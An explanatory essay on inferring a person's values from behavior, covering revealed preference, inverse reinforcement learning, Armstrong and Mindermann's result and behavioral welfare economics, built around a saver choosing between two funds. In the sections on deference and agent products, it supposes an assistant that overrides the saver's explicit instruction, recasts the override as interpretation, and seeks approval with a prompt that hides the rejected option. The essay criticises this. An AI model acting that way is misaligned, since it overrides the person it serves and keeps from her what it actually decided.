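# Inferring a Person's Values from Their Behavior, and When to Defer to the Inference

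## From a record of behavior to a decision made for someone

Value inference means estimating what a person cares about from what they do. Economists have long made such estimates from purchases. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, use clicks and viewing time, and language models can use whole conversations. The estimate matters most when another person or a program uses it to decide on the person's behalf, because an error then leads to a purchase or an email the person didn't want.

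A behavioral trace is the record left by an action, such as a click, a purchase, a message or a choice between two options. Software collects these traces, infers a value from them, scores the available options against that value, and then acts. That last step may be as minor as reordering a list or as serious as moving money.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, describe nearly the same chain inside recommender systems. Any recommender, they write, has to represent the items competing for attention, model the user's preferences and values, and select and order the items accordingly. On large platforms, the order typically comes from a weighted sum of predicted engagement (such as clicks, likes and viewing time), predicted survey answers, and scores from classifiers that check content against platform policy. A recommender leaves the user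 to choose from the ordered list, but an assistant with access to a brokerage account can also make the choice for the user.

### A saver and two funds

Suppose a saver with $20,000 tells such an assistant, "Get me the highest return." The assistant can also see from her records that she buys second-hand clothes, takes trains when she could fly, gives $15 a month to a group that campaigns against coal, and reads about the climate most weeks. She can choose between two funds (the figures are invented). Fund A includes oil companies, and the assistant expects it to earn 7.0% a year. Fund B excludes them, and the assistant expects it to earn 6.4%. On a climate scale from 0 to 1, Fund A scores 0.2 and Fund B scores 0.8.

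A simple way to combine the two considerations is

score = expected return + λ × climate score,

where λ is the number of percentage points of yearly return she would give up to move from the bottom of the climate scale to the top. Fund A then scores 7.0 + 0.2λ and Fund B 6.4 + 0.8λ, so Fund B wins only if λ is greater than 1. "She cares about the climate" does not settle that. The assistant needs to know how much she cares, measured against return, and on her $20,000 the question comes to whether she would pay about $120 in the first year.

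Her donations of $180 a year may not be evidence about the $120, even though they are larger, because she may think that a campaign against coal does some good and that her choice of fund does none. Errors also accumulate from step to step, and careful scoring in step three can't correct a value that was inferred wrongly in step two. Her partner may use the same card, a single trace usually fits several explanations, and the agencies that issue ESG ratings (scores for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct) often disagree about the same company.

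### Values, preferences and passing wants

A value is a lasting goal that guides a person across many situations. Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition, which *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats: values are "trans-situational goals, varying in importance," that serve as guiding principles in a life. For example, someone who mends coats, keeps an old phone going and votes for the greenest party on the ballot is pursuing the same goal in all three.

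A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, such as the train over the plane for a trip to Lyon, and it may or may not express a value: the traveler might care about emissions, or might just hate airports. A passing want, like a sudden appetite for the fries at the next table, is narrower still. All three can lead to purchases that look alike on a card statement. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, argues that the people who build AI systems have tended to overlook these differences. They treat preferences as concrete instances of values, so they count a system fitted to preferences as fitted to values, although a preference can reflect a superficial or fleeting desire.

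Preferences can be stated, revealed or considered, depending on how an observer learns of them. If a man tells his streaming service that he likes documentaries, that is his stated preference. But he watches talent shows most evenings, and the ranking those choices imply, taken at face value, is his revealed preference, a notion that Li traces to the economist Paul Samuelson. His considered preference is what he would want with adequate information, time and self-control. This might be two documentaries a week and an earlier bedtime, though he has never said so or acted that way.

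Lazar and colleagues add to the idea of revealed preference that people choose only among the options they notice. Their example is online outrage. Many users dislike the heated tone of public argument but still engage with the posts that contribute to it, perhaps because they underestimate the cumulative harm, see nothing better on the screen, or give in to an impulse. A person may also want a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation but never see an option that would let them express that wish. Similarly, if the saver's bank has never offered her a fund like B, the absence of climate funds from her account is no evidence of indifference.

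A person's considered preference can differ from their stated one, because people say things in a hurry or before they know the facts. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so any system built to serve it has to infer it from what people do or say.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Researchers who test an inferred value need something to check it against, and many use Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values, which originally had ten values. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the range covered by those ten into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people, in 15 samples from 10 countries. Their analysis distinguished all 19 and largely supported the order the theory predicted.

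That order is a circle. Two values are close together if a single act can serve both, and far apart if acting on one tends to frustrate the other. For instance, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes two broad oppositions across the circle, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The table below lists the values in order around the circle, so the last value is also next to the first.

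| Region | Values, in order around the circle |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation; hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power through dominance over people; power through resources |
| Conservation | Face (keeping up one's public image); personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) |
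| Self-transcendence | Humility; benevolence as caring; benevolence as dependability; universalism as concern for everyone's equality and justice; universalism as care for nature; universalism as tolerance |

The boundaries between values are fuzzy. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the continuum of colors, which can be divided into more or fewer bands, and hedonism, face and humility all lie on borders between regions. The position of care for nature, the value that matters most for the saver, is also unsettled. The theory places it between the other two kinds of universalism, but in more than half of the samples given an earlier version of the questionnaire, it appeared beside humility.

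The saver's instruction, "Get me the highest return," is enough to rank funds but not to identify the value she is pursuing. We therefore can't assume that her case sets care for nature against power through resources on this map. A high return is a means, and she may want the money for safety or for her children. If she wants it for her children, her motive is benevolence, which lies on the same side of the circle as care for nature.

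The current Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives one of the items for care for nature as "It is important to her to care for nature." An item for power through resources in the 2012 version is "Being wealthy is important to him." The researcher is therefore still inferring the value, but from self-description rather than conduct.

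Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually look at priorities instead of raw scores. Suppose the saver rates the three nature items 6, 5 and 6 and the three wealth items 3, 4 and 3, and averages 4.2 over all 57 items. Subtracting 4.2 from each group's average leaves care for nature at about +1.5 and power through resources at about −0.9.

Such scores are more reliable for some values than for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items for one value are with each other and has a maximum of 1. It ranged from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for care for nature. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* found the same two values at the extremes, at 0.59 and 0.87. A standard result in psychometrics is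 that nothing can correlate with a noisy score more strongly than the square root of that score's reliability, which limits what any test of value inference can find. If alpha stands in for reliability, a program that inferred everyone's humility perfectly would still correlate with Wang and colleagues' humility scores at only about 0.69, against 0.90 for care for nature. A poor match on humility may therefore be partly due to noise in the questionnaire scores.

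The theory's evidence also had a gap. By 2012 Schwartz and colleagues had checked the 19 values against beliefs, such as the belief that getting ahead in life takes lots of money, but not yet against behavior, which they named as the critical next step. Value inference depends on the link between values and behavior, because it reasons from what a person does back to what they value.

### Evidence of meaning, or authority over it

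Deference here means letting an inferred value influence or determine a decision made for the person. An assistant can defer in two quite different ways.

The assistant can still try to carry out her instruction, using the inference as evidence of what she means where she left details out. "The highest return" doesn't specify a period or a level of risk. If her messages mention a house deposit due next spring, she probably does not want a fund that could lose a third of its value by then. If two funds have the same expected return, her reading habits are a decent reason to choose the cleaner one.

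Alternatively, the assistant can treat the inference as overriding what she explicitly said. It then buys Fund B, at 6.4%, on the ground that the climate is what she really cares about.

The difference between using the inference as evidence of her meaning and treating it as an authority becomes clear if she adds, "I know Fund A holds oil companies. Buy it anyway." She has now made her meaning clear, so the inference is no longer needed as evidence. As an authority it would still apply, because its force never depended on her having been unclear.

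The test is useful because an override can easily pass for interpretation. An assistant that bought Fund B could say that by "highest return" the saver surely meant the highest return among funds she would find acceptable. Such a reading is sometimes right. A friend asked to book "the cheapest flight" is right to skip one with three changes and a night on an airport floor, because almost anyone would reject it on sight. The assistant can't rely on similar agreement, because it is unclear whether the saver would reject Fund A.

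The assistant's best argument for speaking up comes from Schwartz's account of how values work. Schwartz writes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. The saver may not have connected her savings with oil. But Schwartz also writes that action is guided by the relative importance of several values, so she may have weighed a value she doesn't mention and given others priority. People also pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A woman who gives to climate campaigns from her salary and wants her savings to grow as fast as possible is not contradicting herself. Her records fit both an oversight and a deliberate choice, which justifies telling her what Fund A holds but falls well short of justifying the purchase of Fund B.

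Overruling her also requires a more accurate inference than breaking a tie does. An inference that is right six times in ten improves a tie-break between equal funds, where a mistake does her little harm, but one used to overrule her would have to be more trustworthy than her own statement about her money.

### Agents with access to the accounts

In the autumn of 2026, ordinary consumers became able to hand all four steps to one product. Meta launched a personal agent named Muse for American adults on September 8. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. The article also quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and that works on their finances,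 among other things. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half of the launch.

OpenAI followed at the end of September with its own agents, called Dots. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can send emails and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, depending on which accounts the user connects.

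According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), both products also have access to traces of a user's behavior, including emails, logins and calendar. Since April 2025, ChatGPT, the service that houses Dots, has also had a background process that goes through past conversations and writes its own memories of the user. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming".

Keverenge writes that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, which would give the saver a chance to refuse. The scoring is over by the time the request appears, and how useful that chance is depends on what the request shows her. If the message reads "Buy Fund B?" and leaves out Fund A and its 7.0%, she can approve it without learning that the assistant set her instruction aside.

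## Why behavior alone does not identify values

Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference in 1938. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, then A is "revealed preferred" to B. Her purchase is therefore evidence about every other bundle she could have bought with the same money at that day's prices.

### What consistent choices guarantee

Purchases can contradict each other, so the method needs a test of consistency. Suppose a shopper's purchases reveal that she prefers A to B, either directly or through a chain (A over C, and C over B). She fails the test if she ever buys B when A is cheaper. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved how much follows from passing it. For any finite list of purchases that passes, there is a utility function on which every purchase was the best she could afford. (A utility function is a rule that gives each bundle a number, and here it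 gives bigger bundles higher numbers.)

By Afriat's theorem, a shopper whose purchases never contradict one another behaves as if she were maximizing some utility function, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. Many usually fit, because her purchases leave some bundles uncompared. Consistent choices can also rest on a mistake, as when a man buys a supplement every month because he wrongly believes it prevents colds. And if prices stay the same while a shopper spends more every week, her purchases can't contradict one another however carelessly she shops, because she couldn't have afforded any week's purchases on an earlier week's budget.

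Even a complete ranking of bundles of goods would show a person's preferences without identifying their values, since someone may buy second-hand coats for the climate or just to save money.

### Two receipts that contradict each other

Suppose that on Monday an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, and a shopper buys one apple and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and one pear. She spends $9 each day, though the other day's bundle would have cost only $6. By Samuelson's rule, she prefers each bundle to the other.

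Afriat's theorem turns the conflict into arithmetic. An economist who wants to explain both purchases needs a utility for each bundle, u₁ and u₂, and a positive number for what an extra dollar was worth to her on each day, λ₁ and λ₂, such that

u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(6 − 9) and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂(6 − 9).

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive numbers.

Each receipt makes sense on its own, but the two support opposite conclusions about which bundle she prefers. Whichever it is, on one of the days she paid $9 for the bundle she likes less when she could have bought the other for $6. An observer can therefore tell that she wasted at least a third of her money that day, but not which day it was.

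The shopper may not have made a mistake. Her tastes could have changed overnight, or the pears could have been for a guest. She bought more of the more expensive fruit both times, so perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Economists have proposed rules for setting some choices aside, but the two days are exact mirror images, so a rule needs information beyond prices and quantities to determine which day's choice to set aside.

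### Inferring goals from actions

Computer scientists face the same problem with longer sequences of behavior. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives points for what happens at each step, and a program searches for the behavior that earns the most points over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behavior. Researchers usually describe the behavior as a policy, a rule for what the person does in each situation.

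*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Martin, in *Lecture6 IRL*, points out that the set includes the function that gives zero points for everything. If nothing earns points, no action is better than any other, so whatever the person does is optimal. (Afriat's theorem avoids this empty answer by requiring that more is better.)

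Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. This method suits a flawless expert better than an ordinary person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features an observer measures always leave out something the person cared about.

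More data does not remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about a person who chooses well but with some randomness, in a world the observer fully understands. However rich the data, the observer can recover her reward function only up to "potential shaping", a change of the form

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. The discount factor γ is how much a point received at the next step is worth now, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The person receives a bonus on entering a situation and loses the same bonus, adjusted for discounting, on leaving it.

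For example, let γ be 0.97 per day and let Φ be 1,000 for a party and zero for everything else. She then gains 970 points at the party and loses 1,000 to a hangover the next day. Discounted to the day of the party, that loss is 0.97 × 1,000 = 970, which cancels the gain, so she behaves exactly like someone who feels nothing about parties. The ambiguity is harmless while her circumstances stay the same, because both reward functions rank every course of action identically. But a cure for hangovers would be worth a great deal to her, because it would remove the loss and leave the gain, while someone who feels nothing about parties would have no use for it.

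An assistant that learns from a person's shopping and then invests her savings is in the same position, because it applies a reward function inferred in one setting to another. Watching people in several settings helps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by combining information from multiple environments.

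### Goals and ways of choosing

In the party example, the observer at least knew how the person chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn from behavior without that knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her "planner", which turns goals into behavior and contains all her good sense, biases and forgetfulness. Her policy is π = p(R). The observer wants to know R but sees only π. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

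Their theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: whatever R may be, let p be the planner that produces π regardless of its input. A second construction is more troubling because it leaves the person's goals intact but reverses them. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with a reward function whatever p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

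(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A rational person with goals R and an anti-rational person with goals −R therefore act alike in every situation. The table applies this to the saver's monthly gift to the campaign against coal. All the rows predict the gift equally well. The last column covers only the climate.

| Her way of choosing | Her goal | The fund that would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Does what best serves her goal | A stable climate | B, without oil companies |
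| Does what worst serves her goal | A ruined climate | A, with oil companies |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever her goal | None | Either |
| Does what best serves her goal at that moment | To do exactly what she does | Whichever she would pick herself |

Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function R, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

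Opposite goals can fit the same act even if we rule out implausible cases like the saver who wants a ruined climate and always defeats her own purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a hand of poker played by a sensible person. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens can beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that four tens are improbable. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but each explains her call when paired with a different belief about Bob's cards. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann add that interpreting those hands already requires many assumptions about how people think.

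### Simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists always have more than one explanation that fits their data, and they tend to keep the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether doing the same would let an observer identify a person's values from behavior. They measured the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair that fits the behavior also yields the policy, because a program can apply p to R. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The routine-follower and the woman who wants to do exactly what she does come very close to that minimum. A programmer can describe the first by adding "ignore the goal" to the policy, and the second by adding "one point for following the policy, otherwise none". Reversing the signs of both p and R also takes only a few symbols. A preference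 for short programs therefore ranks a person with no goals among the best explanations and barely distinguishes R from −R. This holds for programming languages in which these small operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one most people would accept, is much longer than the minimum. Their evidence is that human error is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include every such detail.

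A good objection to the conjecture is that an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one available. If people do act by pursuing goals with imperfect plans, the shortest program for their behavior may contain those goals and plans, in which case the sensible pair would be near the minimum too.

The objection doesn't settle the sign of R. A physicist could write a theory with two minus signs that cancel and lose nothing, because both versions make the same predictions. But an assistant takes only R from the pair and pursues it with its own competent planning, so the second minus sign is no longer there to cancel the first. A difference of a few symbols in program length is a weak safeguard against an assistant doing the opposite of what someone wants.

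Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People constantly judge each other's wishes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Building in a model of human error

One reply is to write down assumptions about how people err. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and a weakness for immediate pleasure, two common failings. It mentions someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats human error as random noise might predict this person's behavior well and still conclude that they want to smoke.

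Their model represents impatience by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved thirty days later, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the values are 100 and 55 again, and the person switches to the $100.

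Evans and colleagues applied the model to invented characters on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest path toward the cafe but goes into a donut store she passes. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the store. The program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the path. Unless Alice's choices are very noisy, she must like the cafe more than donuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when she passed them.

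In one test, a character eats donuts on two outings and goes to the cafe on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the cafe, whereas a version that didn't allow for a weakness for immediate pleasure inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the character prefers the cafe.

That agreement is weak evidence. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. Other people's guesses were also the only available standard, because an invented character has no real preference to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The guesses also depended on background knowledge. After seeing signs that the character liked the cafe, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for the detour to the donut store. Among people without that background,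 false beliefs and a simple liking for one place were more popular explanations.

The program also treats the person's undiscounted preferences as her real ones, so it favors what she wanted when she set out for the cafe over what she wanted at the donut counter. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the three outings don't establish it.

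### When the model of error is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so a model's usefulness depends on how much inaccuracy it can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyzed this tolerance for the three most common models of choice in the field. The strictest assumes that people always choose optimally, and it tolerates no inaccuracy.

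The Boltzmann model does better. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably they pick the best one. An observer can be wrong about β and still recover the person's full ranking of policies. Even if the formula is wrong, the observer will recover the best policy as long as, in every situation, the person chooses the best action more often than any other. This condition fails for someone who gives in to temptation on most days.

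None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. They had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observer's discount factor is off by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred and true reward functions, and at 0.5 the two are practically unrelated.

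In the party example, the pleasure of 970 and the misery of 1,000 cancel at a discount factor of 0.97. An observer who assumes that factor can therefore add both to anyone's reward function, even multiplied by 100, without changing the predicted behavior. If the person's true factor is 0.96, the multiplied version leaves a surplus of 1,000 points in favor of parties. If it is 0.98, the same version leaves 1,000 points against them, and either amount could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

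These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate say explicitly that a single badly matched pair of reward functions is enough to void a guarantee. An observer could reasonably rule out people for whom a party is worth 97,000 points, but doing so is another assumption about what people want. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions in this way might restore some guarantees, provided the true one is still among them.

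Less extreme cases than the party are common, though. With drinking, overspending and putting off work, the pleasure now and the harm later may nearly balance, so a small error about someone's impatience can reverse the conclusion about what they value. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future also vary widely. Better models do seem to help in practice. Skalse and Abate's longer article cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors that shrank as the model improved. But these results don't guarantee that an inference about a particular person is correct.

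An observer can also be wrong about the options a person had, as with the saver whose bank never offered her a climate fund. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that this error can be catastrophic.

### Narrower claims and further evidence

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the whole set of reward functions that fit the behavior of several imperfect people, rather than a single one, given a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the best. A limit like this would also show which of the two receipts reflects the shopper's preference. If we knew that she wasted no more than a tenth of her money on Monday, we could conclude that she prefers Monday's bundle and made her mistake on Tuesday. But someone would have to set that limit using information that isn't in the receipts.

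*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's way of behaving is fixed. It notes that earlier models of human error assume this, whereas people often find out what they like by trying things. If the shopper had never eaten a pear before Monday, Tuesday's purchase is probably the better guide to their preferences.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, asking a person what she wants only produces more behavior, because a policy covers everything she does, including what she says. The saver who wants a ruined climate but always acts against that goal would tell the assistant that she wants a stable climate. The observer can treat speech as evidence about goals only by assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

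That assumption is much easier to accept than a precise figure for someone's impatience, because people rely on it in every conversation and can ask again when an answer seems odd. But it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values, and other research in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Still, if the shopper says, "I misread the price of pears on Monday," she tells the observer which purchase to disregard, something the two receipts could not show.

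## How behavioral welfare economics decides which choices count

The shopper could settle the conflict between her two receipts by saying that she had misread a price. Most records of behavior include no such explanation, and conflicts in them are common. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported in 1998 that people who order food for a later day tend to pick something richer if they are hungry when they order. Cafeteria customers are more likely to take a snack at eye level. A person's choice can therefore change with the way the options are presented.

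Behavioral welfare economics studies what makes people better off when their choices conflict like this. Economists in the field need a rule for which choices to count, and so does an assistant that acts on someone's behalf.

### Options and framings

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes every decision by the set of available options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses, but that someone choosing for her would not treat as mattering in itself. Examples are the order of a list, the default option, when she decides, and a number she happened to see just before deciding.

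They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Samuelson could rank two bundles from one purchase, but under this relation one contrary purchase cancels the ranking, so we can't use the two receipts to rank either bundle of fruit above the other.

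The line between an option and an ancillary condition is partly a matter of judgment. An economist could remove any conflict between a person's choices by describing the options more finely. If "cake chosen at the table" and "cake chosen a week ahead" count as different goods, she can choose one and reject the other without contradicting herself. But cake that someone else chooses for her would then be a third good, and the economist could learn nothing about it from her own choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest treating the circumstances of choosing as ancillary conditions. A car's color is part of the option, because it is the same whoever chooses the car.

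### Three options under two framings

Suppose the saver's app offers Fund A, Fund B and a cash account, and can list either the returns or the companies in each fund first. The table shows her choice from every menu under both layouts (the choices are invented).

| Options on the menu | Her choice, returns listed first | Her choice, companies listed first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and cash | A | A |
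| B and cash | B | B |
| A, B and cash | A | B |

She never picks cash when either fund is available, so she unambiguously chooses A over cash and B over cash. She picks A over B under one layout, though, and B over A under the other. An assistant can therefore rule out cash but can't use these choices to decide between the two funds.

If the framing effect were stronger, fewer of her preferences would count. If seeing the oil companies first made her prefer cash to Fund A, only her preference for Fund B over cash would still count. If it reversed her whole ranking, none of her preferences would.

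P* requires agreement across all framings, so each additional framing can remove comparisons but never add one. If the framings produced unrelated rankings, a given pair would keep the same order across two framings half the time, and across five framings one time in sixteen. Observing several environments helped with inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumed that the person had one stable goal. Without that assumption, observing more settings can leave the observer with fewer conclusions. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices across all conceivable situations might be so inconsistent that they are "essentially useless as a normative guide", but they hope that choices are much more coherent within any one area of life.

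The size of the menu can also cause a conflict. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper, loosely based on a well-known experiment, who takes strawberry jam whenever the shelf has only one other flavor but buys nothing when it has thirty. P* leaves open whether he is better off with strawberry, which he picks when the decision is easy, or with nothing, which he chooses with every flavor in front of him.

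The ranking that remains, P*, is at least coherent because it can't contain a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. Offered all three, she would have to pick one, but she never picks y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most informative ranking that never overrules a choice. Any other ranking that treats everything a person chooses as possibly best for her compares fewer pairs of options.

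### Discarding suspect choices

A rule that never overrules a choice is of little use to a smoker who wants to quit but lights up every evening. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst remove suspect choices before applying P*. If the analyst discards the choices the saver made with returns listed first, she unambiguously chooses B over A, but if the analyst instead discards those she made with companies listed first, she unambiguously chooses A over B. Either cut produces a complete ranking, so whoever decides which choices to discard also decides which fund she gets.

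Timing raises the same difficulty. Someone may plan one thing the day before and do another when the moment comes. One view is that the plan is the better guide, because it was made before temptation set in. Another is that the later choice is better, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone can't show which view is right. Evans and colleagues had already chosen the first view when they wrote their program, which favored the plan to eat at the vegetarian cafe over the donuts.

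Economists often justify discarding choices by calling them mistakes. Bernheim warned in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) that this reasoning is often circular. Most studies define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. An analyst who reasons this way can classify either of the saver's choices as the mistake.

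### A definition of mistakes

Bernheim could not escape the circle by finding the true preferences some other way, because he doubts that they exist. In his view, people probably don't carry a complete ranking in their heads. They weigh up the many things they care about only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may vary with the context. He therefore defines a mistake by what a person believes about her options. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

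- It rests on a picture of the options and their outcomes that conflicts with information available to the person. Bernheim calls this "characterization failure".
- She would choose a different available option in a setting where she had the picture right.

In his example, a woman named Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again. Her false belief alone doesn't make it one, since she may like pears better than apples anyway. This test doesn't require knowing how much she likes any fruit, or even that she expected bananas.

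The definition also separates two kinds of regret. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she forgot the box had pears in it, she has identified a false belief that an analyst can check.

Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi applied the idea to investments. One asset is $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 in 15 days. They are worth the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. If someone would pay $12 for the first and $18 for the second (invented figures), the wording has affected him, but the difference alone doesn't establish which price is wrong. If he also fails a test of compound interest, the analyst has grounds to discard the $12 and keep the $18, and can calculate that the misunderstanding would lose him at most $6. In their experiment, a course on compound interest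 improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations in the right direction on average. But people were responding to the motivational parts of the course and raised their valuations indiscriminately, so their decisions were no better overall.

Bernheim holds other economists to the same standard of proof. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the store adds it at the register. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that, in their own survey, shoppers leaving the store knew about the taxes. The tag may have made people think about handing money to the government and so changed what they cared about at that moment, so the conflict between the two choices does not prove that either was a mistake.

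The assistant can check for such a mistake by asking the saver whether she thinks Fund A holds oil companies. If she says no, but the fund's documents list them and she switches to Fund B when told, her choice of A was a mistake by Bernheim's definition. If she already knew, her donations and train tickets are not grounds for discarding her choice.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about ways of getting them. He defers to all direct judgments, but to indirect ones only when they are correctly informed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that this distinction protects many choices from being overruled. He argues that hardly anyone wants apples as an ultimate goal, and that almost every choice that concerns a regulator is about means. Bernheim had partly anticipated this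 objection. If Norma ultimately wants a state of mind, then even her choice of fruit is indirect, but she has eaten enough apples and pears to know what they do for her. This reply works well for fruit but is weaker for a pension or a first mortgage, where people have little experience.

### People who go against the default

Applying Bernheim's tests requires answering a factual question, and a log of clicks rarely contains the answer. An observer also usually sees each person under only one framing, so they can't tell whose choice would have changed under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what the observer can still learn about a group.

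In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions: which policy a customer faces is unrelated to her wishes, the policy doesn't change what she wants, anyone who would choose the same way under both policies wants what she chooses, and making an option the default may lead people to choose it but never leads them to reject it.

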